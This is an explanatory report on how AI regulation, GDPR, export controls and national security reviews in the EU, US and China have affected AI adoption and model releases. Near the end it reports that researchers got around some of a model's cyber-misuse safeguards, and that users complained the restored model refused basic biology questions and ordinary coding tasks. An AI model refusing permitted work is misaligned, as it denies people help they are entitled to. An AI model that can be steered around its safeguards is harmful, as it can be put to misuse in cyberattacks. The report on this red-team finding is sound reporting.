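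His position has been hard to predict. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he said that he didn't mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. He had also told them that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He seems to accept some control of dangerous AI as long as it doesn't make the United States lose its lead, which leaves much more room for national security rules than for rules on hiring or lending.

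### Data centres and the courts

State and local governments, rather than the president or Congress, control most decisions about where companies may build data centres. Counties and cities regulate land use, and state regulators influence the price and supply of electricity. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year pause on applications for new data centres.

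Local limits often move a project instead of ending it. That same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a planned data centre. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer redesigned the project to use less water and continued on land outside the city.

Shulman expects local governments to welcome such projects for the revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else, gets a large part of its tax revenue from them. Yet in 2025 its supervisors ended automatic approval of new ones, even where zoning had allowed them. National rivalry has less influence on a county board than on a president, because local residents put up with the noise and power lines while most of the benefit of winning an AI race would go to people elsewhere.

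Private groups are also trying to stop AI development through the courts. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. Their case is difficult because a judge who granted their request would have to block an industry that Congress has chosen not to restrict. But a judge, unlike a legislator, doesn't have to weigh the claim against an industry's campaign donations or threats to move abroad.

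### China's rules and its adoption targets

China regulated generative AI before the EU or any American state had a comparable law in force. Its Interim Measures, in effect since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies must keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

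The Chinese government softened the Interim Measures before issuing them. Abiri notes that it dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its demand for a level of accuracy that no developer could have achieved. It kept the political controls. Scholars see the changes as an effort to help Chinese firms compete, but Abiri cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

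The final rules still caused delay. Regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months while they assessed it. Approvals then sped up, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 generative AI services.

The Interim Measures do not cover companies that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public. A steelmaker can therefore use a language model to plan production without filing anything under them. This helps explain how China can censor chatbots while its "AI Plus" plan aims for over 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and aims for a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

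Trump's claim that Chinese companies face no comparable limits is therefore wrong about public chatbots. It is more accurate about AI used inside factories and offices, which China's government promotes, while the EU plans to regulate high-risk uses such as hiring.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, which Shulman used as his imaginary haven, already tries to attract AI companies with light rules. It has no general AI law like the EU's. Since 2019 its cabinet has been able to grant temporary licences for new technologies that existing law doesn't cover, so a company can test a product before the government writes rules for it. The country also offers low taxes, long-term visas for skilled workers and cheap energy.

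In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach five gigawatts, with OpenAI among the first partners. But the project needs American chips, and the United States decides whether to license their export. It is hard to say how much the country's light rules helped attract the project, because the Emirates have also offered enormous amounts of capital. The country does restrict some uses of AI. For example, its media regulator forbids people to depict national figures with AI without permission.

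### Two theories of regulatory competition

Economists and lawyers have two main theories about what happens when countries regulate the same industry differently. In one, called the race to the bottom, companies move to the most permissive country, and other governments loosen their rules to keep them. OpenAI has warned of such moves, calling them "regulatory arbitrage".

The law professor Anu Bradford describes the opposite outcome, which she calls the Brussels effect. Companies obey a large market's strict rules because they want its customers. They may then sell the same product everywhere because making several versions would cost more, so the rules spread without any other government adopting them.

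Which theory fits depends partly on how expensive it is to make separate versions. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in a strict market, where compliance costs it $100 million. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would lose it another $50 million, while maintaining a second version would cost $300 million. A single compliant version then costs $150 million in total, two versions cost $400 million, and leaving the strict market costs $2 billion. The developer chooses one version, and the strict rules spread. But if it can switch a feature off in the strict market for $5 million, two versions cost only $105 million, and the strict rules stay at home. (These figures are invented.)

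The Brussels effect should be stronger for rules about how companies train and test models than for rules about individual features, because a developer won't want to train a frontier model twice but can easily switch off emotion recognition for European employers. Access to large markets does influence developers. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, although Meta refused.

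The record supports parts of both theories. Britain delayed a planned AI law, partly because ministers feared it would drive away investment. Yet California and New York have adopted disclosure rules for frontier developers that resemble some of Europe's. Competition among American states has not reliably led them to loosen their rules, or the federal government would have had much less state regulation to override.

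Neither theory covers direct political pressure. Abiri describes how the United States has threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressed its allies to deregulate. A government may yield to such pressure to protect its trade or its alliance with Washington, even if no AI company is about to leave.

### Does loosening buy a lasting lead?

Abiri argues that giving up safeguards to win the AI race makes sense only if three things are true: a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down substantially, and the lead adds more security than giving up the safeguards takes away. He thinks all three are false.

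On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through published models and researchers who change jobs, and better algorithms let developers who are behind do more with fewer chips. A country that removes its safeguards may therefore gain only a few months over its rivals.

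The claim that rules cause little delay has weaker support. Abiri notes that the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and reforms. He also cites a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. These cases show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but they don't show that it is faster than no regulation. ERNIE Bot, which he cites to show that China regulates AI, also fits the claim poorly, because its six-month wait was about as long as the gap that Scher and colleagues think a Chinese developer would need to close if the United States paused.

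Critics can also question what the shrinking gap means, because a standard test of knowledge cannot show large differences between the best models once they answer most questions correctly. On one such test, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

The best answer to Abiri is that a lead of a few months could become much more valuable. Suppose the ability of AI systems doubles every year. A country six months ahead then has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI begins to do most AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. The leader might then gain a decisive military advantage before the follower could copy its methods. Past convergence is a poor guide to that situation because people did most of the research during the period Abiri measured.

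Abiri replies to a version of this argument that faster, more powerful AI would also be harder to recall or contain, so safeguards would matter more. That is a good reason for a government to keep safeguards, but it wouldn't reassure a government that expected its rival to go ahead anyway. His case is therefore much stronger while progress remains gradual than it would be if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

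Even then, loosening some rules would gain a government little. Rules on developing and testing frontier models could affect which country leads, but a bank's duty to explain a loan decision is very unlikely to. Colorado's retreat and most of the EU's delay concern uses such as hiring and lending. Loosening those rules may save companies money and let them adopt AI sooner, but it does little to keep a country ahead in frontier research.

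## What rules have measurably done to AI adoption

Headline figures show European and American firms using AI at similar rates. If strict rules held AI back strongly, European firms should use it much less. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. In the United States, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

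These numbers don't measure the same thing. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, and most American employers are that small. Small firms use AI least, so leaving them out of the American figure too would raise it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows how much size matters: 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. But the European survey is about a year older, and adoption has risen quickly since.

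The survey questions have also changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Eurostat added an eighth technology to its list of AI technologies in 2025, so part of the rise in EU adoption from 13.5% in 2024 comes from the wider definition.

Surveys of individuals find much higher adoption rates than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably use it without their employer's knowledge, or work for a firm whose survey respondent didn't count chatbot use as AI use by the firm.

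China's figures vary even more. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. That is about 54% of internet users. S&P Global (2026) found that 89% of the online adults it surveyed in China used such tools. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. China Innovation Watch cites an estimate of 47.5% of industrial firms, up from 9.6% a year earlier, but warns that a fivefold jump deserves scrutiny.

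| Place and date | Population | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | Firms with at least 10 workers | 20% |
| United States, December 2025 to May 2026 | Firms with employees | 17–20% |
| United States, November 2025 | Individuals, generative AI for work | 41% |
| China, 2025 | Larger manufacturers | Over 30% |
| China, December 2025 | Whole population, generative AI | 43% |
| China, 2026 survey | Online adults, generative AI | 89% |

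Nobody can rank the three on these numbers, let alone attribute any difference between them to regulation. Comparisons within the EU are more useful because one office sets the survey questions and the main laws are the same in every member state.

### One law, very different levels of use

In 2025, 42.0% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 37.8% in Finland, 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply in all four countries, yet Danish firms were eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones.

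EU law could still reduce adoption everywhere. Denmark might be at 50% without it, for example. But it can't explain why Romania is so far behind Denmark. Some national authorities enforce the GDPR more strictly than others, which might account for some of the spread, but there is no obvious reason to think that enforcement differs enough to explain an eightfold gap.

Company size better explains the differences in AI adoption. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind large ones in every country studied. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms used AI in 2026 but only 15.3% of small ones (Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026). Size doesn't explain all the differences, though, since only 26% of Bulgaria's large firms used AI in 2025, less than half the EU average for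 large firms.

AI adoption has also continued to rise quickly under EU law. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year. At the time, the EU's duties on general-purpose models were already in force and its high-risk duties were approaching. In Latvia, the overall share of enterprises using AI rose from about 12% to 18.5%.

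### What firms give as their reasons

Eurostat asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it why they decided against it. The AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, gives the answers for the whole EU:

| Reason | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
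| Worries about data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% |

In 2025, 11.1% of EU businesses had considered using AI but were not using it. Of these, 53.6% cited legal uncertainty. They make up only about 6% of all EU businesses, which weakens the case for blaming regulation.

Many of the businesses that cited legal uncertainty also lacked expertise, so clearer law alone would not have solved their problem. Since 70.3% of the group lacked expertise, at most 29.7%, or 3.3% of all businesses, could have cited legal uncertainty without also lacking expertise. If all of these had adopted AI, the EU's adoption rate would have risen from 20% to about 23%.

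This estimate leaves out the roughly 69% of EU businesses that neither used AI nor had considered it, because Eurostat did not ask them for a reason. Some may not have considered AI because they expected legal trouble. More of them probably saw no need for it. In an official American survey in early 2024, firms without plans to use AI most often answered that it did not apply to their business. Eurostat's figure for "not useful" is low partly because it did not ask businesses that had not considered AI. The estimate also misses firms that already use AI but would use it for more if the law were clearer.

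Legal uncertainty seems to rank below skills everywhere as a barrier to AI adoption, but whether it ranks above cost varies. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 8.1% of all large EU firms cited unclear legal consequences and 5.5% cited cost. In Spain, cost ranks above legal uncertainty. INE, the national statistics office, gives 82% for missing expertise, 69% for cost, and 61% each for data protection and legal uncertainty. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of small and mid-sized EU firms in which cost and skill shortages also held back wider use.

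Firms' complaints are also a poor guide to what is holding back AI adoption in a country. Among medium-sized firms, those in Denmark were the most likely to cite missing expertise, at 15.4%, although Denmark leads the EU in adoption. This is probably because more Danish firms have tried to install AI and found out what they lacked. Uncertainty about the law is also a different problem from strictness. A clear rule, even a demanding one, could help a firm that doesn't know whether it may enter customer records into a chatbot. The European Commission makes roughly this argument.

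### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Surveys record only what managers believe about a rule, so to measure its effects, economists need a case in which it suddenly applied to some people and not to others like them. This happened in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, arguing that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models. ChatGPT went offline in Italy at the start of April and returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

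Several teams compared how much Italians' work changed with how much the work of people in neighbouring countries changed over the same weeks. If both groups' work would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference is the effect of the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. After Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italian users released about half as many finished versions of their programs for two business days, then returned to their earlier rate. Such releases are rare, however, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

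Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and after the ban. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive. About 23% of them produced something on an average day, and the ban raised that share by two percentage points. ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in early 2023, and beginners may have spent longer fixing it than they would have spent writing their own.

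Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over about four months and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among novices, who lost the most. They think four days is too short to see the effect, because programmers work in cycles of designing, writing and testing. The studies also defined novices differently, with Kreitmeir and Raschky including about half of their sample and Bonabi and colleagues only the newest quarter.

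The longer study fits a month-long ban better, but it leaves more time for unrelated events to affect Italy alone. Neither team knew which programmers had been using ChatGPT, so both measured an average across users and non-users. If a third of the Italian programmers had been using it, an average fall of 6.4% would mean an average fall of about 19% among users.

The ban also seems to have hurt financial analysts' work. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues looked for signs of machine-written text in analysts' reports. They found that during the ban, Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Their earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to the technology did around 9% worse than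 shares in less exposed firms. That is a large difference for a four-week ban. Investors may have feared a longer ban or further restrictions, or the estimate may have picked up something else.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the ban's first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's index of search interest. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. Many companies forbid such tools on their computers, so a ban of this kind probably restricts firms more than individuals. If it does, surveys of firms would exaggerate its effect on the population.

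Substitutes were also available. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, and so did Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The ban therefore shows the effect of losing one popular product rather than all AI tools.

When ChatGPT returned, the Italians' productivity went back to its earlier level relative to the French and Portuguese, as one would expect after a short delay, although novices had not fully recovered after four weeks. Banning the AI agents of 2026, which can do a day's programming on their own, would cause a larger loss and create more pressure to evade or repeal the ban. A four-week experiment with an early chatbot can't show which of these would happen first.

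### What the GDPR did to apps, investment and data

The GDPR has been in force since May 2018, so economists can follow its effects over many years. It has also delayed more AI products in Europe than any other law so far.

Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the departing apps had few users. The researchers worry more about the apps that were never launched, since nobody can predict which new app will succeed and fewer launches should mean fewer successes. The findings are limited because the Play Store is a worldwide market, which left no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and because Google was also removing low-quality apps during those years.

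Investors also became more cautious. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law. They estimated that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and that the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These are short-run effects, from a period when nobody yet knew how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

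In the study most directly relevant to AI, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare how ordinary European companies and similar American ones used data. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison suggests they would have without the law. They estimate that the GDPR acted like a 20% increase in the cost of data.

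None of these studies measures what people gained in privacy, and deleting records a firm never needed counts as a loss in the data. The results also can't be applied directly to advanced AI. A company will accept a 20% surcharge on data if an AI system halves its wage bill, so the surcharge matters most where the gain from AI is small.

There is no comparable evidence yet on the effects of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Economists can study only how companies prepare for them.

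### Products that reached Europe late

Several companies have launched AI products in the EU after other markets, or left the EU out. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Company's reason or the known obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Irish regulator wanted more information on privacy |
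| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | No specific law named |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Withheld | – | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months | No specific law named |
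| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. Apple said this could endanger its users' privacy. Apple also opposes the law, so it has an interest in letting customers blame the EU for a missing feature. Companies also stagger launches for ordinary reasons, such as translation and a shortage of computing power.

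Most of these delays lasted months, and companies mainly cited data protection and competition law rather than the AI Act. The wording of the law may have mattered less than how regulators applied it. Britain kept a near copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet Bard and Claude launched there at the same time as in the United States.

When a product launches late, AI adoption is also delayed by less time than the product is, because people can use a competing one. Europeans waited ten months for Claude but could use ChatGPT in the meantime. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were releasing most of their new models in Europe on the same day as in America, and the remaining delays mostly affected features tied to personal data or to a phone's operating system.

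Meta's withheld models are the exception, because the licence excluded developers based in the EU. Meta did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. European developers could turn to open-weight models from Mistral or from Chinese companies, which anyone can download and run. If the strongest models in some future field came from only one or two companies, a decision like Meta's would harm Europe much more.

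### Driverless cars

It is easier to see how much time permits take with driverless taxis than with chatbots, because a driverless taxi usually needs permission for each state or city, while a chatbot can launch in a whole country overnight.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Arizona required little paperwork. California requires permits from two agencies, one for the vehicle and one for carrying paying passengers, and Waymo could not charge the public for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023, almost three years later. The permits account for at most about 17 months of that gap, because San Francisco is harder to drive in than suburban Phoenix and Waymo only began driverless rides there, for its own employees, in March 2022.

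Waymo grew rapidly after that. It provided about 10,000 paid rides a week across all its cities in May 2023, more than 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in early 2026. San Francisco became one of its largest markets, so the late start did not keep use there permanently low.

Regulators can also stop a company that has already started. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, but passengers in San Francisco rode with Waymo instead. New York has been stricter. When the city let Waymo test up to eight cars in August 2025, a trained specialist still had to sit behind the wheel.

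China's national government sets the general framework for driverless taxis, and cities issue the permits. Baidu won permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, a year before Waymo won similar permission in San Francisco. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu's Apollo Go service provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides, or about 240,000 a week, close to Waymo's level a few months earlier. Both services expanded one city at a time, despite operating under very different political systems.

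Europe permitted driverless vehicles early but has deployed few. Germany legalised them in approved areas in 2021, and EU rules from 2022 let manufacturers register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. At the end of 2025, no EU city had a driverless taxi service close to the American or Chinese scale, and Volkswagen was still testing its vans in Hamburg with safety drivers.

Germany's permissive law did not bring it driverless taxis. The 1,500-vehicle limit can't have been the direct obstacle, since Waymo's entire fleet was about that size in mid-2025. The limit may have discouraged investors, who want to know that a successful service can expand. A company also still has to get its operating area approved country by country. But Europe also had no developer with Waymo's money or experience, and the American and Chinese leaders started in their own countries.

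### Delay or a lower ceiling

The San Francisco permits, the late chatbot launches and the Italian ban delayed use by one to 18 months, after which it grew or recovered. The GDPR looks more like a lasting limit. Firms were still using less data two years later, and because the law imposes a continuing cost rather than a waiting period, there is no reason to expect them to catch up completely.

Adoption figures do not yet show a ceiling for AI in Europe. Finland's gain of 17 points in a year suggests adoption there was still on the steep part of the S-curve. Romania's low figure could reflect either a later start or a lower ceiling.

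Counting the firms that use AI could also miss a limit on how much of their work AI does. In the October 2026 survey reported by The Brussels Times, 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms used AI or related management software, but most described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. No statistical office publishes comparable figures for the share of work done by AI in the EU, the United States and China.

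Caution and unreliable software could explain the 2% as well as rules could. It will be easier to tell these explanations apart after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk duties are due to apply to hiring and lending. If Danish banks then automate fewer loan decisions than similar British banks, and the gap persists as the software improves, that would be the first good evidence that the AI Act has reduced how far AI adoption can eventually go.

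## How national security policy both speeds and slows AI

Most rules whose effects economists can measure are civilian, and they usually slow AI gradually through permits, fines and extra costs. National security officials can act much faster. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models within hours, three days after their release. But the government also wants its armed forces to adopt AI quickly and fears losing its lead over China. So far it has held back US companies' models for days or weeks, while it has restricted China's access to chips for years.

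### From few guardrails to early testing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems. When the company planned to add another 70, the White House objected. It cited national security, but it also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, so officials wanted to limit access to the model partly to protect their own.

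In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of trying to beat China by innovating without guardrails.

Fear of falling behind still influenced the next step, an executive order on government review of AI models. A draft would have asked developers to submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. President Trump signed the order on 2 June with the window shortened to 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow their releases,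 according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

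### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and the government learned of their report.

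The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

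This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export controls can apply inside the United States because US law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". A firm in Chicago with one French engineer would have had to keep her from using Fable 5, so the restriction on foreigners had the effect of withdrawing the model within the United States.

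Rivalry with China may have helped cause the shutdown. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) cites reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. If those reports are right, fear of losing an advantage slowed the use of AI in this case, because officials withdrew a leading model rather than let a rival benefit from it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group included over 100 organisations, federal agencies among them, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

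In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company described what it had done to resolve the dispute. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also made several commitments to the government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
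- Anthropic investigates significant weaknesses quickly and tells the government about them.
- The company supplies research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- It works with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for testing.

The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints from some users that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. For them, the intervention made the product somewhat less useful even after the delay ended.

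The direct loss to adoption was small, because people could use other models for those 19 days. The indirect effects could last longer. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every internal tool that calls a frontier model, identify which foreign employees can access it, and plan how to reroute or disable it. That work makes adoption more expensive, especially for firms with staff in many countries. Foreign customers have also learned that they can lose access to an American model in one evening. DeepLearning.AI's article argues that such limits give other countries a strong reason to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers.

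### GPT-5.6 and the government's guest list

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

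OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies the next day. It had expected to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company accepted this as the fastest route to a broad release, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

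| Model | Start of restriction | Access for selected users | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | None | 1 July | 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June, over 100 American organisations | Not planned | 14 days for those organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 26 June, about 20 companies | 9 July | 13 days |

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, telling Axios for its July *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the June order. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down its main competitor's best model, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

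Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is the most a president can impose without Congress. He sees no obvious basis in existing law for making companies submit their models. The Fable 5 directive suggests that this limit matters less than it seems, because even if the government can't demand a model for testing, it can threaten to restrict foreigners' access, which in practice can close the model to everyone. Anthropic complied with the directive the same day, before any court could rule on whether the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority.

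### A testing procedure kept secret

The government has since replaced these improvised talks with a procedure, but has not made the details public. Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August and reviewed it with invited companies. Everyone else, including American allies, had to guess how it would work, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration reached an agreement that month with a nonprofit that had sued for key documents about the framework, but later refused to hand them over (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

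Officials have reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and the test might reveal useful attack methods. Secrecy about deadlines, who gets early access, or which results would lead officials to object is harder to justify. A developer that doesn't know these things may wait longer than necessary, or release a model and see it withdrawn. Early testing doesn't remove the risk of withdrawal. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, and the government still intervened three days after the release.

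Companies also delay releases themselves. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety rules. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. On 3 September OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations, but promised paying customers access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

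### Did pressure or better safeguards reopen the models?

One explanation for the short shutdown is that both Anthropic and the administration had strong reasons to avoid a long one. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It was also preparing to sell shares, and Bove points out that the government's ability to switch off its products at will could hinder the sale. The administration had just cut its review window by two thirds to avoid slowing American companies, so a ban lasting months would have been surprising.

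Anthropic's own account of the flaw supports this reading. The company tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, and found that they could produce the same results without any special technique. If that is right, fixing the flaw in Fable 5 made almost nobody safer, and the main change between 12 and 30 June was that the two sides had agreed on terms to end the dispute. A longer ban would also have kept Americans from using an American model because of a capability already available in Kimi K2.7.

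The other explanation is that the government stopped a model over a specific problem and allowed its release once the company had fixed it. The sequence of events fits this explanation well. Trusted American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, the public got Fable 5 back only with the new filter in place, and CAISI tested the safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The administration also obtained lasting promises of early access that it could not have demanded under its own order. GPT-5.6 likewise went from limited access through further tests to general release.

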